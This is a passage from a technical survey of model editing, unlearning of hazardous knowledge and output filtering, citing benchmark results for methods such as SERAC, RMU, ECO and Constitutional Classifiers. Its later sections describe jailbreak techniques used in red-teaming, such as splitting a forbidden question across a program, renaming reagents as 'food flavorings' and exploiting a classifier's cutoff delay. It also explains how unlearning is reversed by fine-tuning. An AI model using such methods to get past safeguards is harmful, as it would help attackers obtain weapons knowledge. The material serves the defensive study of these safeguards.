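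The original model's answer is therefore unchanged whenever the gate stays closed. The order of edits doesn't matter, because adding them one by one produces the same cache as adding them together. Each edit takes up about 3 kilobytes. In the researchers' tests, performance hardly changed between 1 and 75 edits, but the weight-editing tests involved thousands.

With ten edits to a question-answering model, SERAC gave the right answer to 98.6 percent of in-scope questions and changed 0.9 percent of out-of-scope answers. A harder test set added questions about consequences of the edits and out-of-scope questions with similar wording. On this set, SERAC answered 91.3 percent of in-scope questions correctly and changed 2.8 percent of out-of-scope answers. MEND, which trains a network to predict weight changes, answered 47.8 percent correctly and changed 25.5 percent of out-of-scope answers.

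Most of SERAC's remaining errors came from the gate. It recognized 98.5 percent of easy in-scope questions but only 85.5 percent of hard ones, although the counterfactual model could answer 98.7 percent of the hard ones correctly. On a separate fact-checking task, the gate wrongly treated 29 percent of hard out-of-scope claims as in scope. Many of the claims differed only in a number, such as 105,000 versus 111,000 deaths, and a short numerical summary of a sentence can easily miss such a difference.

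Success also depends on which model answers. When the researchers used the same gate but gave the retrieved edit to the original model, success on the harder set fell to 27.8 percent. That model, T5-large, has only 770 million parameters and, unlike the counterfactual model, was not trained to use stored edits. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) describes a newer method that doesn't use SERAC's counterfactual model. The method raises the probability of the edited fact and lowers that of the outdated one while the original model writes its answer.

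*Aging with GRACE* (2022) introduced GRACE, which puts the gate inside the model. At one layer, GRACE keeps a codebook of entries, each with a key, a value and a radius. The key is the activation that the edited question produced. If a new activation falls within the radius of its nearest key, GRACE uses the stored value; otherwise the layer runs as usual. If a new edit falls inside an old entry's radius but needs a different answer, GRACE shrinks that radius and adds a second entry. A small radius protects other facts but can miss a paraphrase whose activation falls just outside it.

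*WISE* (2024) combines weight editing with a gate. It keeps one layer's original value matrix and makes all edits in a second version, called a side memory. As *REPAIR* (2025) explains for methods of this type, the software computes an activation score for each input and uses the side memory only if the score exceeds a threshold. Training widens the gap between the scores of edited and unrelated questions. In WISE's test on zsRE, nearly all unrelated questions scored below the threshold, while edited questions and new paraphrases reached the side memory. But edits that share a side memory can interfere with one another.

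### The two designs on the same questions

Fang and colleagues compared AlphaEdit with SERAC and GRACE on Llama 3 8B after 2,000 edits. The table gives their results in percent, and higher is better.

| Method | Where the edit is | CounterFact success | CounterFact paraphrases | CounterFact locality | zsRE success | zsRE paraphrases | zsRE locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | None | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 | 37.0 | 36.3 | 31.9 |
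| ROME | Weights | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| MEMIT | Weights | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 | 34.6 | 31.3 | 18.5 |
| AlphaEdit | Weights | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 | 94.5 | 91.1 | 32.6 |
| SERAC | Behind a gate | 71.2 | 61.1 | 66.9 | 67.8 | 34.0 | 22.2 |
| GRACE | Behind a gate | 96.7 | 50.1 | 72.2 | 93.6 | 1.0 | 31.9 |

ROME and MEMIT damaged the model, and on zsRE both left it worse at the edited questions than it was before editing. The gated methods mostly preserved other answers better but did poorly on paraphrases. GRACE had 93.6 percent success on the exact zsRE questions and 1.0 percent on rephrased ones. Missed paraphrases alone can't explain the 1.0 percent, because a gate that stayed closed would have left success at the unedited model's 36.3 percent. GRACE may have retrieved the wrong entries, or the test may have been faulty.

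SERAC's locality is also surprisingly low for a method that doesn't change the weights. CounterFact tests locality with subjects closely related to the edited one, so the gate probably fired on many of them. AlphaEdit did best overall at this number of edits, but its own developers ran the comparison, and the number is well below the 5,000 edits at which Suresh and Hariharan saw it break down.

### How the usual tests inflated the scores

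Even the successes in such tables may not be correct answers in the ordinary sense. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found four features of the usual test procedure that raise scores:

- The test question is often identical to the one used for the edit, with no instruction before it.
- The software feeds the model the correct answer word by word and asks it only for the next token each time, a practice called teacher forcing. One wrong token then can't lead to others.
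- The software cuts off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hides any nonsense that follows.
- The score gives partial credit for matching tokens, even if the answer as a whole is wrong.

The researchers replaced these with a more realistic procedure. The model received a task instruction, wrote its own answer and decided when to stop. A second model then judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers tested both procedures on QAEdit, a new set of 19,249 questions drawn from ordinary question-answering datasets, and used only the questions that the unedited model got wrong.

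The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B in percent. The last column gives locality on unrelated questions under the realistic procedure.

| Method | One edit, usual test | One edit, realistic test | 1,000 edits, usual test | 1,000 edits, realistic test | Locality after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer (FT-M) | 100.0 | 56.0 | 92.5 | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| ROME | 98.7 | 69.1 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
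| MEMIT | 96.7 | 64.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GRACE | 99.9 | 1.8 | 36.8 | 2.2 | 100.0 |
| WISE | 91.0 | 12.1 | 52.6 | 7.2 | 10.4 |

GRACE's score dropped from 99.9 to 1.8 percent because the prompt included a task instruction and the model's output was no longer cut to the right length. The researchers separated these two causes in further tests on 3,000 questions. With a bare question and the output cut to the right length, GRACE gave the correct answer 99.2 percent of the time. Adding a task instruction reduced this to 0.3 percent, presumably because the instruction shifted the activation outside the stored radius, so the gate did not trigger on the question that the developer had edited. Without the instruction, but with the model generating until it stopped on its own, the score was 30.1 percent, because the model often gave the right answer and then continued with repetitions or false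 statements.

The second fault also affected weight edits. With a bare question, ROME's score fell from 95.4 to 47.8 percent once the model could choose when to stop. But the instruction alone reduced the score only to 78.3 percent. ROME averages its key over many contexts, which may be why the change affects it less than it affects GRACE.

The near-perfect scores in the older literature therefore don't show how often an edited model answers correctly. Some comparisons between methods remain valid. For single edits, ROME and MEMIT beat GRACE and WISE under the realistic procedure on all three models and all three datasets. Under either procedure, 1,000 edits made one at a time ruined the model with ROME and MEMIT, while GRACE kept unrelated answers intact. Plain fine-tuning retained the most edits but lost nearly all unrelated answers on Llama 3.

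The study didn't test SERAC or AlphaEdit, so their ranking under realistic conditions is unknown. Suresh and Hariharan matched AlphaEdit's published success scores, but their edited models often wrote incoherent text, and they couldn't determine whether the edits or a fault in the published code caused this.

This problem affects Liu and colleagues' success rates more than their results on declining abilities, because an exam such as MMLU doesn't depend on how researchers score the edits. Matching a batch edit is only as useful as the batch edit itself, and when Yang, Sun and colleagues gave MEMIT all 1,000 facts in one batch, fewer than 30 percent of the answers passed the realistic test.

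### Whether the consequences follow

A person who learns that Boris Johnson has replaced Theresa May as British prime minister can work out that the prime minister was born in New York, not Eastbourne. MQuAKE tests whether an edited model can do the same, using multi-step questions that require it to combine the new fact with facts it already knows.

Weight edits do badly on this test. Fang and colleagues report that GPT-J scored 5.0 percent after editing with AlphaEdit, and 9.1 percent when it could write out its reasoning. With MEMIT it scored 3.4 and 6.1 percent. AlphaEdit had 99.8 percent success on CounterFact with the same model, so GPT-J could favor a new fact almost every time but still rarely use one. GPT-J is old and fairly weak, and may have failed many of these questions even with facts from its own training.

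A gated method can fail at two points. The scope classifier may not link a question about a birthplace to an edit about a prime minister, and then the original model answers "Eastbourne". If the classifier does link them, SERAC's counterfactual model receives only the question and one stored edit, and a small model may not have learned where Johnson was born. A question that depends on two edits is harder still, because SERAC retrieves only the best match. SERAC's 91.3 percent score on the harder question set comes from questions that test simpler consequences, such as whether Theresa May is still prime minister.

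Training can teach a model to reason with a new fact instead of attaching an answer to one subject's name. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes a method that presents each new fact within a story and trains the model on questions that require several steps. The stories helped on every dataset tested. When the researchers added the edits in five successive batches, Qwen3's performance on earlier batches declined only modestly, and its MMLU score did not fall. The edits are still always on because they change the weights.

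## Unlearning by changing the model or by screening the question

Unlike an edit, unlearning should leave the model unable to answer questions about the forget set, without changing its answers about the retain set. A developer could achieve this exactly by training a new model without the forget set. This is too expensive for a large model, so researchers look for cheaper ways to get a similar result.

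Some unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from the model, while others leave it there and stop the model from using it. An ordinary exam can't distinguish the two, because a model will fail questions about growing anthrax whether it lacks the knowledge or a filter blocks its answers. The difference matters once somebody can remove the filter or retrain the model.

Most results below come from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need but leave out the most sensitive details. Each has four options, so random guessing scores about 25 percent. Researchers usually use the MMLU exam to test whether a model retains the knowledge it should keep.

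### Scrambling the activations on hazardous text

Li and colleagues also introduced RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), an always-on method that later papers commonly use as a baseline. It fine-tunes the model to minimize

loss = average of ‖h_new − c · u‖² on forget text + α · average of ‖h_new − h_old‖² on retain text

As in the loss for circuit breakers, h_old and h_new are a token's activations before and after the change, here at one chosen layer. u is a random vector of length 1 that stays fixed throughout training, c is a large number, and α balances the two terms.

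The first term pushes the activations of all hazardous text toward the same meaningless vector. Because c is large, these activations become much longer than usual, and later layers can't process them properly. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues) showed mathematically that this lowers the model's confidence in the tokens it predicts. The second term keeps the activations of harmless text where they were. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it.

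The forget text was biology papers and GitHub documents, and the retain text came from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless texts on biology and computing, but RMU worked better with a retain set unlike the forget set, because similar text could reteach the model what it had just unlearned. As a result, the training did not show the model how to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology.

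In Zephyr 7B, RMU lowered the WMDP biology score from 63.7 to 31.2 percent and the cybersecurity score from 44.0 to 28.2 percent. The overall MMLU score fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 percent. But the score on MMLU's virology questions, which a medical student might ask, fell from 52.4 to 25.9 percent, about the level of guessing.

These results are from 2024, and RMU has done less well on a newer model. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, applied it to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and lowered the model's WMDP biology score only from 83.2 to 44.1 percent.

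Li and colleagues argued that RMU does more than hide the knowledge. They trained probes to pick the right option from the altered model's activations, and the probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer. But the weights may still hold knowledge that a simple classifier can't find in scrambled activations, and a short round of fine-tuning usually brings it back.

### Forget words that act as triggers

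Like a circuit breaker, RMU acts differently depending on the input, even though it has no separate gate. The model has in effect learned its own gate, with a threshold that nobody chose.

Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, tested this hidden gate for false alarms. They replaced one of the wrong options in ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the WMDP forget set. In most subjects the new option was absurd, so the questions should have become easier, if anything.

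Models did much worse after unlearning. RMU reduced the accuracy of Zephyr 7B by 19 percent. The average reduction for RMU and two variants was 23.3 percent. Six other methods, which train the model to disfavor the forget text or to prefer answers such as "I don't know", reduced accuracy by 43.3 percent on average and by 58.4 percent in the worst case.

Dang, Hoang and colleagues compare this to a backdoor attack, in which someone trains a model to misbehave whenever a trigger word appears. Unlearning accidentally trains the model to connect words in the forget set with scrambled activations, so those words scramble its activations even when the question is about something else. A larger c, which makes the scrambling stronger, made these errors more common.

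An always-on change to the weights can therefore act conditionally, and the condition can be as crude as the presence of one word. The researchers also conclude that unlearning hides knowledge rather than erasing it. The recovery of the knowledge through fine-tuning is better evidence for this than the false alarms, since a model could lose the knowledge and still react badly to the word.

Their remedy adds a little random noise to the retain-text activations that the model must match during training, so that it learns to tolerate small disturbances. This restored 66.3 percent of the lost accuracy on average across RMU and its variants, but only 34.2 percent for RMU itself. WMDP scores hardly changed. The mathematical guarantee is modest, because even under the researchers' assumptions the noise has at most a one-half probability of canceling a forget word's effect.

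### Screening the question

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and put an instruction or a filter in front of it. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) tested a very simple version of each in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*. The always-on instruction appeared before every question: "If the query can be used to create a weapon, answer incorrectly." The filter used Llama 2 7B to check whether a question concerned subjects such as biology or computer science and, if so, whether it would suit a general college exam. If it was on such a subject but unsuitable for an exam, the software told the main model to give a random incorrect answer.

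The table compares both with RMU on Zephyr 7B, in percent. The last two columns are the MMLU subjects closest to the forget set.

| Method | When it acts | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Virology | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Never | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 52.4 | 65.0 |
| RMU | Always on | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 25.9 | 45.0 |
| Instruction | Always on | 48.7 | 39.8 | 46.1 | 41.6 | 66.0 |
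| Filter | Conditional | 47.5 | 37.4 | 56.6 | 48.2 | 64.0 |

The instruction and the filter removed about the same amount, but the instruction lowered the MMLU score by 12 points, while the filter lowered it by 1.5. RMU removed far more than either, but it did much more damage than the filter in virology and computer security. The filter was a general-purpose model not trained for this task, so its scores are closer to the least that screening can achieve than to the most.

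A filter's quality matters more as the forget set grows. TOFU tests whether a model can forget invented authors. One filter used Llama 2, without further training, to check whether each answer mentioned anyone on a list of names. When the list covered 10 percent of the authors, the system answered only 21 percent of the questions about the others correctly. Training a small classifier on top of Llama 2 raised this to 93 percent. A plain search for the names raised it to 100 percent and blocked 92 percent of the questions about forgotten authors. Thaker and colleagues attribute the search's success to a flaw in the test, because nearly every question names the author it is about.

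*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a stronger screening method called ECO. A small classifier estimates the probability that a prompt is about the forget set's subject. If the probability reaches a threshold, the software adds random noise to the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens before the first layer. It changes only one number per token, which is enough to spoil the answer. The software leaves other prompts unchanged.

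A fixed refusal would be simpler, but a model that had never seen the forget set wouldn't refuse. It would guess. ECO therefore tunes the noise strength σ until the outputs look like those of such a model, for example until it scores 25 percent on multiple-choice questions. If d(σ) is the distance from that target, the software runs the model with slightly more and slightly less noise and estimates

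slope of d ≈ (d(σ + μ) − d(σ − μ)) / 2μ

where μ is a small step. It then moves σ in the direction that reduces d. This needs only the model's outputs, so the cost of tuning doesn't include any training of the model itself.

In Zephyr 7B, ECO lowered the WMDP biology score from 64.2 to 24.7 percent and left MMLU at 58.9 percent. At the same noise strength, it lowered the biology score of DeepSeek-V2, which has 236 billion parameters, from 76.5 to 23.2 percent, again without changing MMLU. ECO also separated closely related subjects. When the task was to forget law but keep jurisprudence, RMU cut the jurisprudence score from 74.1 to 37.0 percent, while ECO left it unchanged.

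As with SERAC, the model answers as usual unless the classifier flags the question, so the scores mainly measure how well the classifier works on exam questions written in a uniform style. Liu, Wang and colleagues assume that users' prompts resemble the classifier's training data, but people who want hazardous information have good reason to write prompts that differ from it.

A more recent method changes activations instead of the prompt. According to *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), redirecting activations away from the forget material lowered Zephyr's WMDP cybersecurity score from 43.10 to 26.47 percent and its MMLU score from 58.90 to 58.05. The cybersecurity score is slightly better than RMU's, and the method leaves the weights unchanged.

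### Counting tokens before clamping

SAE latents can serve as both the gate and the correction. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, call their version Dynamic SAE Guardrails, or DSG. It works in four steps:

1. The developer runs forget and retain text through the model and compares each latent's average squared value on the two. From the latents that respond most disproportionately to forget text, the developer keeps the strongest 20 or so.
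2. For each retain text x, the software computes ρ(x), the share of tokens on which at least one of these latents is active. It sets a threshold τ at the 95th percentile, so that 5 percent of the retain texts exceed it.
3. When a prompt arrives, the software computes ρ for the whole prompt and compares it with τ.
4. If ρ is above τ, the software clamps all the chosen latents to a large negative value at every token. Otherwise it changes nothing.

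If τ is 30 percent, a 20-token question must contain at least seven tokens that activate a forget latent before the gate opens. A history question that mentions a virus once would pass unchanged, so DSG should be less prone to the single-word false alarms that Dang, Hoang and colleagues found. But it can miss a short hazardous request inside a long harmless document, as can a probe that averages over a prompt.

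Static clamping, an earlier method by Farrell and colleagues, has no such check. It sets a chosen latent to a negative value wherever that latent is active, whatever the rest of the text is about. Because it acts on each token separately, it changes harmless text that happens to activate a latent, and it does nothing at tokens in hazardous text where the latents are inactive. DSG avoids the first problem by checking the whole prompt and the second by clamping the latents at every token once the prompt is flagged.

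Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, still checked individual tokens but used a stricter test. They had noticed that latents are often slightly above zero for no good reason, which triggers static clamping too often. Their Clamp Prime method clamps the chosen latents only when they exceed a threshold slightly above zero. Refusal Clamp uses the chosen latents only for detection. If any of them exceeds 0.05, it clamps a different latent, one labeled as related to refusal.

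The table gives percentage scores before and after each correction. Both teams used 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, but their results aren't directly comparable. Muhamed and colleagues used the chat version and only questions it answered correctly in all 24 orders of the options, so their scores start at 100. Khoriaty and colleagues used the base version and complete test sets.

| Method | Tested by | What opens the gate | WMDP biology | Selected MMLU subjects |
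|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Muhamed and colleagues | No gate | 100 → 50.0 | 100 → 99.5 |
| Static clamping | Muhamed and colleagues | An active latent at a token | 100 → 59.2 | 100 → 99.0 |
| DSG | Muhamed and colleagues | The share of such tokens in the prompt | 100 → 29.6 | 100 → 99.3 |
| RMU | Khoriaty and colleagues | No gate | 58.6 → 31.5 | 57.1 → 58.3 |
| Clamp Prime | Khoriaty and colleagues | A latent slightly above zero | 58.6 → 29.9 | 57.1 → 55.2 |
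| Refusal Clamp | Khoriaty and colleagues | Any chosen latent above 0.05 | 58.6 → 27.2 | 57.1 → 53.5 |

DSG brought WMDP accuracy close to the level of guessing with almost no loss of accuracy on the retained subjects. Muhamed and colleagues separated two sources of its advantage over static clamping. The first is their method of choosing latents, which lowered WMDP accuracy by 8 percent on average compared with the older method when both used static clamping. The second is the check on the whole prompt, which allowed much stronger clamping. At strengths above 100, static clamping removed the hazardous knowledge but also lowered MMLU scores, while DSG kept them above 99 percent.

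Clamp Prime and Refusal Clamp did a few points better than RMU on forgetting and a few points worse on retention. To combine the two measures, Khoriaty and colleagues multiplied the share of above-chance accuracy the model kept on MMLU by the share it lost on WMDP. Refusal Clamp scored 0.82, RMU 0.81 and Clamp Prime 0.80, which is practically a tie. Refusal Clamp pushes the refusal latent to a negative value, which should make the model refuse less, so its lower accuracy probably comes from disrupted activations rather than refusals.

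DSG can work without forget or retain data. Muhamed and colleagues selected 20 latents whose written descriptions matched "Biology" and tried several thresholds. With the best threshold, 60 percent of tokens, DSG still outperformed RMU. However, a gate built this way presumably opens for much of ordinary biology, and the MMLU subjects in this test were history, geography, computer science and human aging. Neither DSG nor the two clamping variants were tested on the virology questions on which RMU did badly.

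A harder test used BBC articles as both forget and retain text, so the gate had to distinguish articles of the same kind. DSG removed 98.5 percent of the model's ability to answer questions about the forgotten articles and reduced its knowledge of the retained ones by 4.2 percent, but word-for-word recitation of the forgotten articles fell by only 44.2 percent.

### Confining the knowledge to removable parts

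All of these methods start with a finished model in which hazardous and harmless knowledge share the same weights. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes controlling where the model stores knowledge during training. Training computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which each weight should change. The method masks part of the gradient depending on the training text, so that text on a given subject changes only a chosen region of the network, which the developer can later delete.

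Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined this into selective gradient masking. They trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. The software treated three groups of text differently:

- On articles labeled as biology, it used the whole model but updated only the reserved weights.
- On a tenth of the other articles, it switched off the reserved weights, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them.
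- On the remaining articles, it trained the whole model as usual.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. The finished model has no gate, so the deletion affects every input. The conditional step came earlier, when a classifier sorted the training articles.

The method works well even when that classifier makes mistakes. Once the reserved weights have started to specialize, training on unlabeled text about the same subject mostly changes those weights too. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. When they left 20 percent of the Spanish text unlabeled, the model trained on 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens, but after the deletion it was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. If a developer filters the training data instead, the model learns in full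 from whatever the filter misses. The leak into the remaining weights also shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

The method slowed learning of general knowledge by an amount equal to 5 or 6 percent of the training compute, but it made the biology about as hard to restore as if the model had never been shown the articles. Fine-tuning on a mix of biology and other articles took 350 steps to bring the model back to the level of one that had learned biology normally. Models trained on filtered data needed 325 to 350 steps, and a model treated with RMU needed 50.

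These models are tiny by current standards and too small for WMDP to give meaningful scores, so the researchers measured only how well the models predict biology text. The method also requires training from scratch, so it cannot be applied to existing models.

Jin and colleagues removed that last restriction in October 2026 with a method called REX. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many separate components, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. REX does the following:

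1. It finds the experts that hazardous text uses more than general text does, copies them as new experts, and weakens the originals.
2. It continues training with masked gradients. Hazardous text changes only the new experts, and general text changes only the old ones.
3. It trains the router to send hazardous tokens to the new experts and keep general tokens away from them.
4. It deletes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to clean up what remains.

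In Qwen3.5, deleting the new experts lowered the WMDP biology score by 48.4 points and changed the MMLU score by less than 3. Jin and colleagues then put the models through ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens. The WMDP biology score of the model treated with RMU rose from 44.1 to 78.3 percent, while REX's rose from 32.4 percent, its score after the cleanup, to 42.8 percent.

This is the strongest result so far for removing knowledge from a current model. In the process that Jin and colleagues describe, the developer does the later training with the new experts attached, so that they can absorb hazardous knowledge that the training brings back, and deletes them again before release. But someone who downloads the public version and fine-tunes it doesn't have these experts, so the rebound could be larger.

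### Whether screening counts as unlearning

The formal definition of unlearning requires a model's weights to be statistically indistinguishable from those of a model trained without the forget set. A screened model doesn't meet this definition because its weights haven't changed. Thaker and colleagues report that many researchers therefore consider fine-tuning necessary for true unlearning. Liu, Wang and colleagues accept the point and describe their aim as "weak unlearning", which requires only the outputs to match.

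Thaker and colleagues reply that fine-tuning doesn't yet justify the stronger label either, because it is brittle and nobody has shown that it meets legal requirements for deleting personal data. They also argue that the definition is the wrong standard in practice. If a company has already published the weights, no later change can withdraw the data. If it hasn't, users see only outputs, and a filter can keep the data out of those just as well as fine-tuning can.

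The reply shows that fine-tuning may be insufficient, but not that a filter is enough. A filter is also awkward for privacy, because to block questions about people who asked to be forgotten, the company must keep a list of their names or a classifier trained on their data. Liu, Wang and colleagues, for example, trained their classifier for the invented authors on the entire forget set.

Tests by Muhamed and colleagues suggest that neither approach is ready for a strict privacy standard. One measure checks whether the model still shows statistical traces of having trained on the forget set, and a score within 5 percent of zero is good. DSG scored 12 percent on news articles and −23 percent on the Harry Potter books, while RMU scored 75 and −98 percent. Only one method, which trains the model to predict the forget text badly, scored within that range on either set, and it destroyed 98 percent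 of the knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

For misuse, the legal definition matters less than whether an attacker gets help, which depends on who holds the weights. A company that runs the model on its own servers can screen every question and switch the screen off for approved virologists or security researchers. If it uses a method that confines knowledge to removable parts, it can instead give approved users the complete model and everyone else a reduced one. But anyone who downloads a model can delete a filter or clamp from the surrounding code. Khoriaty and colleagues call this trivial and limit their own method to models with closed weights. A developer who publishes weights has to change the weights themselves, and RMU is a poor choice for this because fine-tuning quickly restores the knowledge it was meant to remove.

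Screening is also faster. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that a company may need to act within hours of discovering a problem, and a classifier takes far less time to train than a large model. Thaker and colleagues suggest using a guardrail as a temporary measure until the developer can fine-tune the model.

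## Filtering outputs: blocking what is flagged or adjusting every token

Most of the screens in the previous section act before the model answers, but developers can also correct the answer while the model is writing it. An always-on method changes the probability of every token before the software picks one. A filter leaves the probabilities unchanged and stops or replaces the answer only if a classifier flags the text.

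### Changing the odds of every token

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, combined three language models to make text less toxic. The base model is the one they wanted to correct. They trained a second model, the expert, on harmless online comments and a third, the anti-expert, on toxic ones. At every step, the software computes a new probability for each possible next token x:

p'(x) ∝ p(x) · (good(x) / bad(x))^α

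Here p(x), good(x) and bad(x) are the probabilities from the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, and α sets the strength. The symbol ∝ means the software then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose that a sentence begins "The new teacher is" and only three words can follow. The table uses invented probabilities, in percent.

| Next word | Base model | Expert | Anti-expert | Good / bad | Result at α = 1 | Result at α = 2 |
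|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kind | 50 | 60 | 30 | 2 | 74.1 | 86.5 |
| late | 30 | 30 | 30 | 1 | 22.2 | 13.0 |
| stupid | 20 | 10 | 40 | 0.25 | 3.7 | 0.5 |

At α = 2, the probability of "stupid" falls almost to zero. "Late" also loses more than half of its probability, even though the expert and the anti-expert assign it the same probability, because the total must be 100 percent and "kind" now has most of it. This correction would therefore make it harder to write a story about a teacher who missed the bus.

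If the expert and the anti-expert gave every word the same probability, the ratio would always be 1 and there would be no correction. In that respect the method resembles the graded corrections described earlier. But two models trained on different comments rarely give exactly the same probabilities, so the method adjusts most text at least slightly. Comparing whole models also catches cues that no list of banned words would contain. After "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", for example, a toxic model gives "her" a higher probability than "his", and the formula lowers the odds of "her".

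Liu, Sap and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Large with 10,000 harmless prompts and 25 continuations of each. At α = 2, the correction reduced the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation from 52.0 percent to 12.8 percent. The perplexity of the continuations, measured by a larger GPT-2 model, rose 27 percent, from 25.45 to 32.41. But human raters found the corrected text as fluent as the original, so some of the increase may reflect less predictable wording rather than worse writing.

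Stronger corrections raise perplexity more. Setting α = 3.2 to make continuations more positive raised the share of positive ones on neutral prompts from 50 to 94 percent, but it also raised perplexity from 29.28 to 45.83. The increase would probably be larger if the method didn't first discard every token to which the base model assigns low probability, so that the expert and anti-expert can only reorder plausible words. With the anti-expert alone, toxicity and perplexity were both higher than with the two combined, at 19.1 percent and 52.02.

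Running three models also made generation two to three times slower, but the developer doesn't need access to the base model's weights. Liu, Sap and colleagues corrected a small version of GPT-3 using only the 100 most likely tokens that OpenAI's interface returned at each step, and toxicity fell from 51.5 to 11.1 percent.

Because the prompts were harmless, the loss of fluency affected the kind of request that a filter would usually leave alone. The correction also only makes unwanted text less likely. That may be enough for insults, but instructions for making a nerve agent consist largely of ordinary chemical vocabulary, and changing the probabilities of single words might only reword them.

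### Training a filter from written rules

Anthropic designed its Constitutional Classifiers to stop such answers altogether. They mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a subject. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues argue that someone without expertise needs reliable answers to a long series of questions to make a weapon. In their simplified model, an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, and otherwise gets a partial one. The chance of getting ten detailed answers would be 0.6 percent. An attacker who can retry, or find the missing parts elsewhere, would do better.

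The developer trains the filter as follows:

1. People write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects in plain language. The one for chemistry permits explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbids purifying restricted ones.
2. A model without safety training writes questions about each subject, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and adds known jailbreak techniques. Another model invents further attacks.
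4. The developer fine-tunes language models to classify the results, together with a pool of ordinary harmless text.

The list of permitted subjects matters as much as the list of forbidden ones, because it limits refusals of harmless questions. The developer changes the filter's scope by rewriting the rules, generating new examples and retraining the filter.

The first version had two classifiers, one for the prompt and one for the answer. After every token, the second classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the software cut the answer off once the estimate passed a threshold. Checking every token let users read the answer as the model wrote it. One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to depend on a delay in the cutoff, caused by a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

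### Red-teaming the first generation

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (range 3,242 to 7,417). They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

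None of the 113 reports that testers submitted succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report succeeded on more than five. Many of the best results exploited the grading rather than the filter. Testers rephrased a question until it was nearly harmless, or got the model to write such long answers that some of the content matched the grader's checklist. Anthropic's 2026 summary differs slightly from the paper, mentioning one universal jailbreak found in a bug bounty on the first generation of the filter.

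The prototype refused about 44 percent of traffic on Claude.ai, which would have made it unusable as a product. The figures reported earlier, 0.38 percentage points more refusals and 23.7 percent more computing, come from a later system that covered only chemical weapons. Automated attacks succeeded against that system 4.4 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent against the same model without filters, but the human testers never attacked it. When the researchers applied the improved training method to the prototype's wider range of weapons, the filter refused about 1.74 percent of traffic. So the thousands of hours of human testing don't show how well a filter that adds only 0.38 percentage points of refusals would hold up.

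The researchers also separated the effects of the filter from those of safety training, an always-on correction in the weights. On a sample of the testers' prompts, attacks succeeded about 16 percent of the time on a model with no filter or safety training. Safety training reduced this to 14 percent. Adding the prompt classifier lowered it to 2 percent, and adding the answer classifier lowered it to 0.5 percent. Even the unprotected model's rate was low, probably because testers had changed the questions so much to avoid the filter.

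### The second generation

Checking the prompt and the answer separately left gaps. Some attackers scattered the pieces of a forbidden question through a harmless-looking program and told the model to put them together. Others had the model call reagents "food flavorings", which looks innocent to a classifier that checks only the answer. Such tricks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's score on a graduate-level science test fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent under one trick and 32.3 percent under another.

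Cunningham and colleagues therefore switched to an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the answer together with the prompt. This improved protection but used 50% more compute. They then added a first stage that uses less compute and selects which conversations need the full check, and finally replaced that stage with a probe. The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that produces answers with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's on more than five of eight weapons questions.

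| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050 |

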